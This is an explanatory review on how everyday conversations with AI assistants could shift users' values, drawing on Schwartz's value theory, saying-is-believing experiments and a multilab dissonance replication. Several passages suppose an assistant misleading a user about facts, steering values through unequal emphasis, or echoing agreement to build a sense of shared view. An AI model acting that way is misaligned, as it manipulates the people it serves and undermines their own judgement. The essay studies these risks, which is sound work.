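# How routine conversations with AI assistants may change their users' values

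## What values are and how a conversation could change them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them to write, study and program, and many also bring them private problems. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Adam Fry, head of consumer products at ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI. Psychologists have long observed that people who put a view into words for someone else often move closer to that view. It is a newer question whether this also happens to people who talk regularly with an assistant, and whether any such change reaches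 their values or only their opinions on single issues.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives an everyday example. Someone has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, but their partner prefers their current city. The person asks an assistant what to consider. The assistant lists reasons for and against moving and leaves the choice to the person.

During that exchange, this person's beliefs, attitudes or values could change. A belief, such as that the new salary will cover the higher rent, is true or false. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as the job, the city or the partner's reluctance. A value is a general goal or principle, such as getting ahead or looking after the people closest to you, that guides choices across many situations. Most people hold both of these values and will keep both whatever they decide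 about the job. The decision depends largely on their value priorities, meaning how important the values are relative to one another.

The decision is a poor guide to which of these has changed. Someone who learns that rents in the new city are double may turn the job down while caring about their career as much as before. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead them into taking a forest with endangered species for scrubland, which would not change how they weigh their values. Their weighing would change if they had the facts right but, under pressure they did not notice, came to rank economic needs above the environment.

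### Schwartz's circle

Most research on values in this area uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes nineteen values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict when a person tries to act on both at once. For example, defying an authority fits with valuing independence and excitement but clashes with valuing conformity. Seventeen of the values fall into four larger groups.

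| Group | Emphasis | Narrower values | Half of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | New ideas, actions and experiences | Self-direction (in thought and in action), stimulation, hedonism | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Pursuing one's own interests | Achievement, power (over people and over resources) | Personal |
| Conservation | Order, self-restriction, avoiding change | Security (personal and societal), tradition, conformity (to rules and to other people's wishes) | Social |
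| Self-transcendence | Going beyond one's own interests for the sake of others | Benevolence (caring and dependability), universalism (concern for all, nature, tolerance) | Social |

The remaining two values are each on the border between two groups. Face, the wish to keep up one's public image, is between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility is between conservation and self-transcendence. In the job example, achievement conflicts with benevolence, which belongs to the opposing group.

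The division between personal and social values is a little rougher than it looks in the table. Schwartz and colleagues classed personal security, the wish for safety in one's own surroundings, as personal because it concerns outcomes for oneself. Rahman and colleagues count the whole conservation group, including personal security, as social. Under their scoring, someone who became more anxious about their own safety would therefore look more socially minded.

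Schwartz and colleagues tested the circle on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported the separation into nineteen values and largely supported their predicted order. The team recruited participants by convenience, and nearly two thirds were university students. This sample is suitable for testing how values relate to one another, but not for comparing countries. The positions of some values remain uncertain. Concern for nature, for example, appeared in different places in different samples.

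The same team wrote a questionnaire to go with the theory, now known as the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, and each describes what a person wants or finds important. Respondents rate how much they resemble that person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and researchers infer their values from these ratings instead of asking them to rate "achievement" directly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used an older version of the questionnaire as a benchmark. One portrait in that version describes someone who finds it important to be very successful and hopes that others will recognise her achievements.

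If a person rates every value 5, or every value 3, their ratings don't show which values matter most to them. To measure priorities, researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from their scores. They can then combine the results into a single measure of personal versus social focus. After this subtraction, when the scores for one group of values go up, the scores for the others must go down, even if the person cares about those values as much as before.

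### How stable value priorities are

If adults' values rarely changed, a few months of chatting would be unlikely to change them. Long-running surveys give a mixed picture of how stable values are. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and compared the order of each person's values at the start and end. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.61 and the median 0.70, but a quarter of the participants scored below 0.47, and the youngest generation averaged only 0.48. The participants had all answered every wave of the survey for twelve years, and such people may be steadier than most.

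Leijen and colleagues also took each value separately and asked whether the people who ranked high on it at one time still ranked high later. The average correlation was 0.53 between neighbouring waves, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. If people's values were drifting steadily, the correlation should have fallen far more than this over twelve years. Much of the disagreement between any two waves therefore probably comes from imprecise measurement and passing moods. Earlier studies cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* support this. They found that the correlation was already down to 0.75 after six weeks and was 0.56 after one to two years.

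Other panels give somewhat different figures, as expected given their different questionnaires and age groups. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, followed 270 people in their twenties and found correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Searing, Jacoby and Tyner asked British members of parliament to rank their political values in 1971–73 and again about forty years later, and found remarkable stability. Politicians have unusual reasons to stay consistent, so I would not generalise from them.

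Some of a person's values are firmer than others. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. On average, values were less stable than personality traits (0.55 against 0.75), but among people who considered a value highly important, it was as stable as traits were. The difference was largest for the wish to control wealth and resources, which had a stability of 0.92 near the top of the range of importance and 0.25 near the bottom. Benevolence and security were exceptions, as they were not clearly more stable among people who considered them more important. Overall, the results suggest that an outside influence would more easily change the values a person cares less about.

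Correlations of this kind would be perfect even if everyone's values moved the same distance in the same direction, because everyone would keep their place in the ranking. Averages are therefore needed too, and these do change. In two German panels, of 18 and 26 years, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that all four groups of values kept changing until about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, while self-enhancement became less important. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a similar slow shift towards social values among 10,860 Dutch adults. Migration, having children and economic crises can also change what people value.

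The lasting order of a person's values changes slowly, but the priorities active during a particular judgement can change quickly. Rahman and colleagues explain that a value influences a choice when something activates it, and that the values active at that moment predict the choice best. For example, an hour of reading about careers can make someone think more about achievement, but the influence fades as they turn to other things. Rahman and colleagues also cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to shift people's reported priorities and obtained small to medium effects. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from the gap between the two time scales, because a shift that an experimenter measures in the afternoon may be gone by the evening.

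### Value drift, control groups and effect sizes

Value drift is a lasting, gradual change in a person's value priorities, and it may be welcome or unwelcome. New parents who come to care more about security have drifted, and so has someone who comes to care more about animals after thinking hard about them for a year. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that neither a change in behaviour nor deference to someone else's judgement is bad in itself. Whether a change is legitimate depends on further standards, such as whether the person's judgements are still authentically their own.

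Before asking whether a change is good, researchers need to know that the assistant caused it. If a group of assistant users grew more concerned with others over five years, the Dutch and German evidence suggests that this might have happened anyway. Even filling in a values questionnaire can change people's answers to the next one. Experimenters therefore compare the change among users with the change in a control group, whose members go through the same procedure at the same times except for the one thing being tested. The control group's task affects what the comparison can show, because comparing users with people who read an AI-written text tests something different from comparing them with people who do nothing.

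Researchers often express the size of a difference by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The result is an effect size, written *d*. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the users rise by 0.4 points more than the control group, *d* is 0.5. If the scores also follow a normal bell curve and both groups started with the same average, the average user would now score higher than about 69% of the control group. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect size does not measure how long the difference lasts.

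### Three routes from a conversation to a user's values

An assistant could change the priorities of the person with the job offer through ordinary persuasion. It might claim that people seldom regret a bold career move, and the person might believe this and come to care more about ambition in general. Anyone who reads the conversation afterwards can find the argument and dispute it.

What an assistant chooses to mention could affect users even when it makes no argument. Rahman and colleagues point out that an answer can seem balanced while giving some considerations more emphasis than others. For example, an answer might spend four paragraphs on salary, seniority and future prospects, then add a line about talking it over with the user's partner. Every sentence may be true, and the answer recommends nothing, but the user comes away with their career freshest in mind. Unequal emphasis is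 harder to detect than an argument because the reader has to judge how much space each consideration should have received, but the evidence is still in the assistant's text.

What users write could also change their values. To get help, a user has to describe their situation, including what they want, what they resent and what kind of person they think they are. Later they may draft a message to their partner defending the move. Psychologists call the effect of a message on the person who produces it a self-effect. Rahman and colleagues mention two older findings that give reason to expect one here. After people tailor a message to an audience, they remember and judge its subject in line with what they wrote. People also infer their own attitudes partly from their behaviour, so someone who has just written a page in favour of the job may conclude that they want it.

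These routes will often operate together. People pick up wording from each other in conversation, and from computers too. A user might take a phrase such as "investing in yourself" from the assistant's reply and use it in the message to the partner, where it becomes the user's own statement. Rahman and colleagues treat this borrowing as a possible channel of influence, separate from reading what the model wrote.

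The self-effect is easy to overlook because the natural way to check an assistant for undue influence is to read its replies. Those replies can be accurate, even-handed and free of advice while the user talks themselves into a position. The effect is also hard for the user to notice, because nobody appears to be persuading them.

Experiments can also miss a self-effect when every group does the same writing task. Rahman and colleagues had all their participants, including the control group, write advice before filling in the values questionnaire. That is a sensible way to isolate what the conversation adds, but comparing the groups can't reveal any effect of writing advice that they share. To measure a self-effect directly, an experimenter has to vary what people write, or whom they write it for, and keep everything else the same.

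## Describing someone to a listener with a known opinion

A simple way to look for a self-effect is to have people describe the same thing to different listeners and then check what the speakers remember. The psychologists Tory Higgins and W. S. Rholes did this in 1978, and later teams have mostly reused their procedure.

Participants read a short essay about a man, called Donald in the original and Michael in many later versions. Every passage describes behaviour that a reader could judge favourably or unfavourably. Higgins et al. (2021), in *Shared Reality*, quote a passage in which, once Michael has decided on something, "it is as good as done". He keeps going however long it takes and rarely changes his mind even when he should, so a reader could see him as persistent or stubborn.

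Participants write a description of the man, without naming him, for a listener who knows him and has to pick him out of a group. The experimenter mentions in passing to half of the participants that the listener likes the man, and to the other half that the listener dislikes him. Participants tend to write "persistent" if they were told the listener likes him and "stubborn" if they were told the listener dislikes him. Psychologists call this adjustment audience tuning.

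Participants slant their messages only out of tact, but when they later try to reproduce the original essay as exactly as they can, their versions lean the same way, although everyone read the same text. Their impressions of the man shift too. This is called the saying-is-believing effect, and Higgins and Rholes still found it when they waited two weeks before first asking people to recall the essay.

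A listener's dislike of Michael is some evidence about him, and a sensible person might take it into account even without writing a message. Higgins and Rholes therefore included people who knew the listener's opinion and expected to write a message but never did. These people showed no effect, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to produce it.

### Why a tuned message changes memory

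One explanation is that writing the message is enough to change the writer's memory. A writer who chooses the word "stubborn" later finds it easier to recall details that fit that label. The writer also rehearses those details while writing and leaves the others out. A second possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words and beliefs conflict, which they can relieve by changing the belief. Higgins later proposed a third, shared reality, which is the sense that oneself and another person see a matter the same way and that the common view is therefore right. If he is correct, a message changes the writer's memory only when the writer comes to regard it as true, and that depends on the listener.

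Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tried to separate the effect of writing a description from the effect of the listener. In their first experiment, 65 students in Cologne described Michael to a fictitious student called Armin. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told half of them that Armin had recognised Michael from the description and told the rest that he had not. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered of the essay. Two coders who did not know the group assignments rated the messages and recollections from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

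The feedback came after the writing, so it could not have affected the messages, but it did affect memory. Among students whose description had supposedly worked, recollections averaged 0.84 if Armin liked Michael and −0.63 if he disliked him, an effect size of 1.23. Among students whose description had supposedly failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, so writing a slanted message was evidently not enough to bias their memory.

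Negative feedback on a message might discourage people from repeating it. The next experiment, with 66 students, therefore gave no feedback and varied whether Armin was a fellow university student or a trainee hairdresser, someone the students felt they had little in common with. They tuned their messages for both, but their memory shifted toward the message only when Armin was a fellow student. They also trusted the fellow student's judgement of people more, and those who trusted Armin more showed more memory bias. Their mood made no difference.

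A third experiment combined both changes with 127 students. Students whose descriptions failed again showed no bias in memory. The difference between the student and the hairdresser was smaller than before and not statistically reliable, so the evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger. The slant of the message correlated with the slant of the memory at 0.44 among students who trusted Armin and at 0.01 among those who did not. Echterhoff and his co-authors measured trust rather than assigning it at random, so these correlations support their explanation but don't prove it.

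In 2008 Echterhoff and others varied people's reasons for tuning their descriptions to the listener's opinion. They offered some participants money to do so and told others to exaggerate for their own amusement. The table gives the average rating when the listener liked the person described, minus the average when the listener disliked them.

| Experiment | Situation | Difference in messages | Difference in memory |
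|---|---|---|---|
| Echterhoff and colleagues, experiment 1 | Description succeeded | 1.86 (both groups together) | 1.47 |
| | Description failed | | 0.16 |
| Echterhoff and colleagues, experiment 2 | Listener a fellow student | 3.21 | 1.73 |
| | Listener a trainee hairdresser | 2.24 | 0.46 |
| 2008 study, reported by Higgins et al. | No special reason to tune | 2.10 | 0.93 |
| | Tuning for money | 4.20 | −0.01 |
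| | Exaggerating for fun | 8.40 | 0.02 |

People who tuned their messages to the listener for money slanted them twice as much as people with no special reason to tune, and people who exaggerated for fun slanted theirs four times as much, but neither group's memory changed. *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2010) reports that the same research also found no effect on memory when people tuned their messages to be polite. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that labelling and rehearsal are enough to change memory, since the most slanted messages should then have distorted it most.

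A 2002 experiment by Todorov fits less well, because an explicit instruction to suit the listener removed the effect on people's impressions but not on their memory. Kopietz and colleagues gave a similar instruction and found that memory did not lean towards the listener's view, compared with an effect size of 0.95 without the instruction. I would still not rule out that labelling contributes something.

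The payment result is weak evidence about dissonance, because someone with a financial reason for slanting a description has an excuse and should feel little discomfort. The hairdresser result is better evidence. Higgins et al. argue that tuning for an outsider should cause more dissonance, and so more change, but it produced less change. Participants also had no opinion of Michael before they learned the listener's, so their messages had little to conflict with. Dissonance is a more natural explanation when people write essays against a view they already hold.

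Speakers can come to share a listener's view even when they would not normally rely on that listener. In four experiments that Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins published in 2017, the listener belonged to another group, such as a Turkish student when the speakers were German. The bias toward the listener's opinion grew when speakers actually produced their message, when the person they described was also Turkish (so the listener could be expected to know better), and when three listeners held the same opinion instead of one. With all three conditions, the bias was as large as it was for a listener from the speaker's own group.

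### Replications and partial failures

Many laboratories have repeated the basic finding, but often with fewer than twenty people per condition, and the effect on memory is less dependable than the tuning. In *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), 39 Chinese students described a young man from a newly rich family. They tuned everything they wrote to their audience's opinion, but their memory shifted reliably only for behaviour related to the stereotype of spoilt rich children. For neutral behaviour, the difference was in the expected direction but too small to be reliable with so few students.

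An attempt to extend the effect to larger audiences had mixed results. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, asked 57 Japanese students to describe a laptop to six people. Overall, the audience's opinion didn't affect the students' messages or their later impressions and memories. Only students who trusted an audience that seemed to be a unified group tuned their messages to its opinion and shifted their own impressions to match, and even their memories showed no bias. The coders agreed only moderately about the recollections, which may have hidden an effect on memory. The positive result is also tentative, because it depends on a three-way interaction in a small sample and because the students rated their trust only after giving their impressions, so liking the laptop may have influenced their trust.

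People mostly type to assistants, so it matters whether the effect also occurs without face-to-face contact. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, had 70 Chinese students describe one person by typing and another face to face, in both cases to a member of the research team posing as a participant. The students' recollections leaned toward the listener's opinion either way. Recollections were more negative after typing, whatever the listener thought, but the average gap between speakers with favourable and unfavourable listeners was just under 4 points in both settings. Yin and Liu conclude that typing strengthens the effect of a negative listener and weakens that of a positive one. A simpler reading is that typing seems to have made people harsher without changing how much the listener's opinion influenced them. Questionnaires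 about shared reality did not explain the difference between typing and talking.

### From an impression to a value

None of these experiments measured values. Someone who remembers Michael as stubborn has a changed impression of one man, but may think as highly of perseverance as before. Even the experiments that used topics other than people dealt with attitudes to particular things. Liang and colleagues used a laptop, and Manis et al. (1974) asked people to pass on arguments about a disputed issue to a peer with known views.

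The materials also favour a large effect. Researchers write the passages so that both readings are equally plausible, and participants know nothing else about the man. A person's value priorities, by contrast, rest on decades of experience, and most people can say without help whether they care about their family. Each experiment also involves a single message, and two weeks is a long interval in this research. The experiments make it credible that describing a partner as stubborn to a sympathetic listener could affect how the speaker sees the partner, but they provide no data on whether many such descriptions would eventually change how much someone values loyalty.

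### Whether an assistant counts as a listener

In an earlier article also called *Shared Reality* (2009), Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine set out four conditions for a shared reality. People must perceive that they share an inner state, such as a belief or feeling, with someone else, and not just matching behaviour. The inner state must be about something. It must come from a suitable motive, mainly wanting to understand the thing or to connect with the other person. Finally, people must feel that they have connected with the other person's view. These conditions concern the speaker's experience, so they depend on whether the user thinks the assistant has a view, not on whether it has one.

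The person with the job offer easily meets two of them, because the conversation has a topic, such as the partner's reluctance to move, and the person wants to understand it. Being unsure probably makes tuning more likely. Kopietz and colleagues gave 74 students false feedback on how well they judged other people, and only those who believed they were poor judges tuned their messages. People who ask an assistant about a dilemma are often unsure in this way. A user who words a request strategically to get a better cover letter is closer to the participants who tuned for money.

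It is less clear whether users feel they share a view with the assistant. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine describe a boy who copies everything his sister does, including how she nods along to her favourite song, and she feels mocked rather than understood. Users who notice that an assistant agrees with whatever they say might discount its agreement for the same reason. But assistants are good at producing the signs of a common view. Higgins et al. found that when pairs of strangers discussed ambiguous pictures online, those who voiced agreement and finished each other's ideas reported a stronger sense of shared reality. People with a stronger sense of it felt closer to their partner and surer of what the pictures showed. An assistant can voice agreement and finish a user's ideas in every reply, although these findings were correlations among human pairs.

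People seem to feel less connected to a listener when they know it is a machine. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024), a review, describes a study in which messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they learned that an AI had written them. PsyPost reports a study of only 22 adults, who disclosed more to a chatbot when the researchers introduced it as human. Users of ChatGPT or Claude know they are talking to an AI, so the weaker responses to a known AI are the relevant ones.

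The assistant must also appear to have an opinion. People knew Armin's opinion before they wrote to him, but an assistant usually doesn't state one, so a user can only tune a first message to a guess. People do make such guesses. In research with more than 13,000 participants, reported in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026), candidates stressed their analytical side and played down empathy and creativity when they thought an algorithm was judging them. They believed that AI values analytical thinking most, and this was why they did it, according to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025). But job candidates want something from their audience, and in the 2008 study, tuning a message for a reward did not affect memory.

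After the first reply, the user has more evidence of the assistant's opinion. If the assistant has dwelt on career prospects, the user may conclude that it favours the move, and in the next message may describe the partner as "stuck" rather than "settled". It would not matter that the user knew the partner long before learning the assistant's opinion. Kopietz and colleagues told some of their 156 students about the listener's opinion only after the students had read about Michael, and found no sign that this weakened the effect.

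Users give an assistant's judgement some weight. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that participants' agreement with an AI's stance on matters of opinion rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after they read its response. People can also confide in a machine without trusting it as much as a person. Mother Jones (2025) describes an experiment at a Dutch music festival in 2019, where nearly 300 people confessed a secret online to either a supposed priest or a simple chatbot. The confessions were equally intimate, and people feared the chatbot's judgement less, but they trusted the human more.

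I think another difference matters more than any of these. Armin supposedly knew Michael personally, while the participants had only read a page about him, so they had good reason to defer to Armin. An assistant knows only what the user has typed about their partner. Its apparent opinion should therefore carry less authority about people in the user's life than about a foreign election or a new law, where it may well know more than the user does. If the effect occurs with assistants, it should be strongest on subjects the user knows mainly through the assistant.

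No published experiment appears to have put an AI in Armin's place and then measured the speaker's memory or impression. *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,035 people talked with chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views. The participants' positions became less extreme. They were writing to a listener whose opinion was plain, but the chatbots also argued back, so the change could have come from what people wrote, what they read, or both.

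## Arguing in writing for a position or a value

To test how writing affects people's opinions without any reply, researchers can have them argue for a position and then ask what they think before anyone responds. Psychologists have done this since the 1950s, usually with positions the writers oppose, so that any shift towards the position they argued for is easy to see.

The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a classic 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did a boring task, and the experimenters then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was interesting. People who received $1 came to see the task as more interesting, while people who received $20 did not change their minds. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance. People who received $20 could justify the lie by the money, but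 $1 was too little to do that, so the people who received it relieved their discomfort by changing their view of the task.

Later researchers replaced the money with a choice. They asked students to write in favour of a policy they disliked, reminded half of them that they were free to refuse, and told the other half to begin. Students who felt free to refuse had no excuse for writing against their own views, so the theory predicted that their attitudes would change more. Psychologists call this procedure induced compliance. Two analyses that pooled earlier studies found average effects of *d* = 0.81 and *d* = 0.51.

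### A test in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers modelled their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten students per group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.40. They fixed their own design and main analyses before collecting data.

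Each student first did an unrelated computer task, then read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. (Two laboratories used a different unpopular policy.) The committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted only arguments in favour, which it would use in its decision. In the free-choice group, the experimenter explained that writing these arguments was voluntary, asked whether the student was willing, and handed over a form to sign. In the second group, the experimenter just told the student to start writing. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

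A third group had the same free choice but suggested other topics for future committees, so its members never argued against their own view. Immediately afterwards, all the students rated their agreement with the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Most had also rated it at least a week earlier, and the table shows changes only for those who answered both times.

| Average rating | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to write | Wrote on a neutral topic, free to refuse |
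|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at least a week before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Agreement after writing (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in agreement | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

After excluding, among others, students who had guessed the study's purpose or would not be at the university the following year, the team had 3,822 left. Students who freely argued for the policy ended up less hostile to it than students who wrote about something else (effect sizes of 0.26 for the final ratings and 0.31 for the change since the first rating). Being offered a choice made almost no difference (−0.03 and 0.02), even though students who were offered one felt much freer to decline than those who were not (*d* = 0.77). The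 pattern held when the team left out students who had ignored the essay instructions, and it did not differ reliably between laboratories.

The essay accounts for only about half of the writers' one-point rise on the nine-point scale. Ratings also rose by about half a point among students who wrote on a neutral topic, perhaps because they too had just read that a committee was taking the idea seriously. The writers still firmly opposed the policy, and they gave their ratings minutes after the essay, so the shift may not have lasted until the next day.

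### Whether freedom of choice matters after all

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) disputed the result about choice in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*. They reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, instead of by the student's group. Among the students who argued against their own view, only those who reported a lot of freedom changed their attitudes to fit the essay. Taken at face value, this would support the old prediction after all.

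However, students' sense of freedom was not randomly assigned. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, point out that someone who strongly opposes higher fees may feel pushed into writing the essay and also be hard to persuade. Feeling free and changing one's mind would then go together even if neither caused the other. Random assignment avoids this problem because strong opponents are equally likely to end up in either group. In the randomised comparison, offering students a choice raised their sense of freedom by two points out of nine but did not change their attitudes.

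Pauer and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance. Among students who wrote on a neutral topic, those who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

A better objection is that the students who were told to write did not feel very constrained. Their average rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, and Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that moderate freedom may be enough to cause dissonance. If so, both groups of essay writers changed for the same reason, and the experiment had no group that really lacked a choice. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies reported even more freedom, and researchers still interpreted those results as support for the theory. This reply is not very strong, because Sleegers and colleagues also consider the earlier studies unreliable.

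In 104 earlier experiments of this type, the median group had 13.5 people, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 people per group. With much smaller groups, a result usually reaches statistical significance only if chance has exaggerated the effect, so the published averages are probably too high.

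### Why the essay changed opinions

The replication counts against versions of dissonance theory in which dissonance arises only when people feel responsible for an act they chose freely. Festinger originally made the broader claim that contradiction itself is uncomfortable. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the difference between the essay writers and the neutral group tends to support this core idea.

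The students who argued against their own view did report slightly more discomfort than the neutral group (*d* = 0.22) and clearly more conflict (*d* = 0.58). But if they changed their attitudes to relieve these feelings, the feelings should help explain the change, and they did not. In the free-choice group, writers who felt more conflicted were less favourable to the policy afterwards. When Vaidis and colleagues adjusted for conflict, the gap between the free-choice group and the neutral group grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points. The students may still have changed their attitudes to relieve these feelings. The firmest opponents may have felt the most conflict and moved the least, or students who had already changed their minds may have felt better by the time they were asked, since the questions about feelings came after the questions about the policy.

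Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that attitudes can change without discomfort, because people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Vaidis and colleagues consider the reports of discomfort evidence against this self-perception theory. That conclusion seems premature, because a student could feel uncomfortable while writing and still infer from the essay that higher fees are not so bad. The missing effect of choice is a more serious problem for Bem, whose theory also predicts more change when people are free to refuse. An observer who knew that a student had been told to write the essay would learn little from it about the student's opinion.

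A third explanation is self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by the arguments they come up with. Irving Janis and Bert King reported in 1954 that students who gave a talk from a prepared outline generally changed their opinions more than students who listened. Speakers and writers tend to choose arguments they find plausible, and they don't look for objections while they are looking for reasons on one side. This explanation fits the replication best, because a good argument for higher fees is just as convincing to a student who was told to find it as to one who volunteered.

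It could also explain why the results differ from those of the audience-tuning experiments, where slanting a description for money left the speaker's memory unchanged. A speaker can slant a description just by saying "stubborn" instead of "persistent", but a student writing three paragraphs in favour of higher fees has to think of reasons.

The replication cannot confirm self-persuasion, though, because it had no group that read someone else's arguments for the policy. The neutral group wrote about other topics and may hardly have thought about the case for higher fees, so considering that case might have been enough to produce the shift, even without writing. The replication therefore doesn't show whether typing out the reasons for taking a job would influence an assistant's user more than reading them in the reply.

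### An exercise in caring about others

The essays on tuition fees changed an attitude. To test for an effect on values, researchers need to have people argue for a value and then measure how important that value is to them.

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, did this with benevolence, the motivation to help and care for others. They ran three experiments with a total of 142 undergraduates, at first in the United States and then also in Israel. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, describe the steps of the 30-minute exercise:

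1. Participants read scientific evidence that focusing on others is beneficial and that people are more benevolent than most of us realise.
2. They went through a checklist of common kind acts, such as offering a friend a suggestion.
3. They recalled an experience of this kind from their own lives and wrote about it.
4. They wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important.

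The control group did a similar exercise about how flexible personality is, so the effect was not simply the result of spending half an hour reading and writing.

The exercise made benevolence more important to participants, with an effect size of 0.53, and made them more willing to volunteer to help others (*d* = 0.64). In the third experiment, benevolence was still more important to them four weeks later, with an effect size of 0.43. Russo and colleagues mention both comparisons between groups and before-and-after tests, so some of these figures may describe change within the group that did the exercise. Comparing them directly with the 0.26 and 0.31 from the essays on tuition fees could therefore mislead.

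The four-week result is the best evidence so far that producing arguments for a value can have a lasting effect, but it is unclear how much of the effect came from producing them. The first step is ordinary persuasion. The second and third remind participants that they already behave kindly, and as Bem would expect, they could infer from this that they are kind people. Participants produce arguments only in the fourth step. An experimenter would have to drop one step at a time to find out which ones matter.

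The samples were also small, with about 24 people in each group if participants were divided evenly. Russo and colleagues calculate that a study of this size would miss an effect as large as the first or last one about three times in ten. The effect of choice on essay writers once had far more published support than this exercise does, but it disappeared in a large sample. After praising benevolence for half an hour, participants could probably also guess what result the researchers hoped for, although this should have mattered less a month later.

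Hardly anyone is against caring for others, so the exercise encouraged a value people already approved of. It may be harder to persuade someone to value power. The higher ratings for benevolence reflect a change in priorities only if ratings of other values did not rise as much.

### Other attempts to change values

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019, the same set that Rahman and colleagues cite as showing small to medium effects. Most of the participants were students, and 14 of the experiments aimed only to strengthen self-transcendence, the group of values that includes benevolence. Seven measured values only after the task. Only two measured values weeks or months later: the four-week experiment by Arieli and colleagues and one with a follow-up after three months. The review therefore provides much more evidence that people's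 ratings of their values can change than that the changes last.

People's values can shift immediately without much prompting. In one experiment, people with both a Western and a Chinese cultural background looked at ten pictures associated with one of the two cultures. They gave more importance to personal values after Western pictures (*d* = 0.40) and to social values after Chinese pictures (*d* = 0.43). In another, scenes from the film *Into the Wild* led viewers to give more importance to universalism (effect size 0.40) and less to conservation (0.53). Neither experiment involved arguing for a position, yet the effects were about as large as the first effect of the half-hour exercise.

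Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin's model of value change has an automatic route, in which something in the environment brings a value to mind, and an effortful route, in which people consciously reconsider what matters to them. The automatic effect is usually temporary unless something keeps triggering it. Looking at pictures uses only the automatic route, while the benevolence exercise was designed to use both, which may be why its effect was still there after four weeks.

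A few of the experiments come closer to isolating the effect of giving reasons. Maio and Olson hypothesized that many values are truisms, which people absorb while growing up and seldom need to defend. Someone may be certain that helping others is important and still struggle to say why. When participants listed reasons why self-transcendence values were or were not important to them, they then rated those values as more important. An assistant that asks a user why loyalty matters to them sets a similar task.

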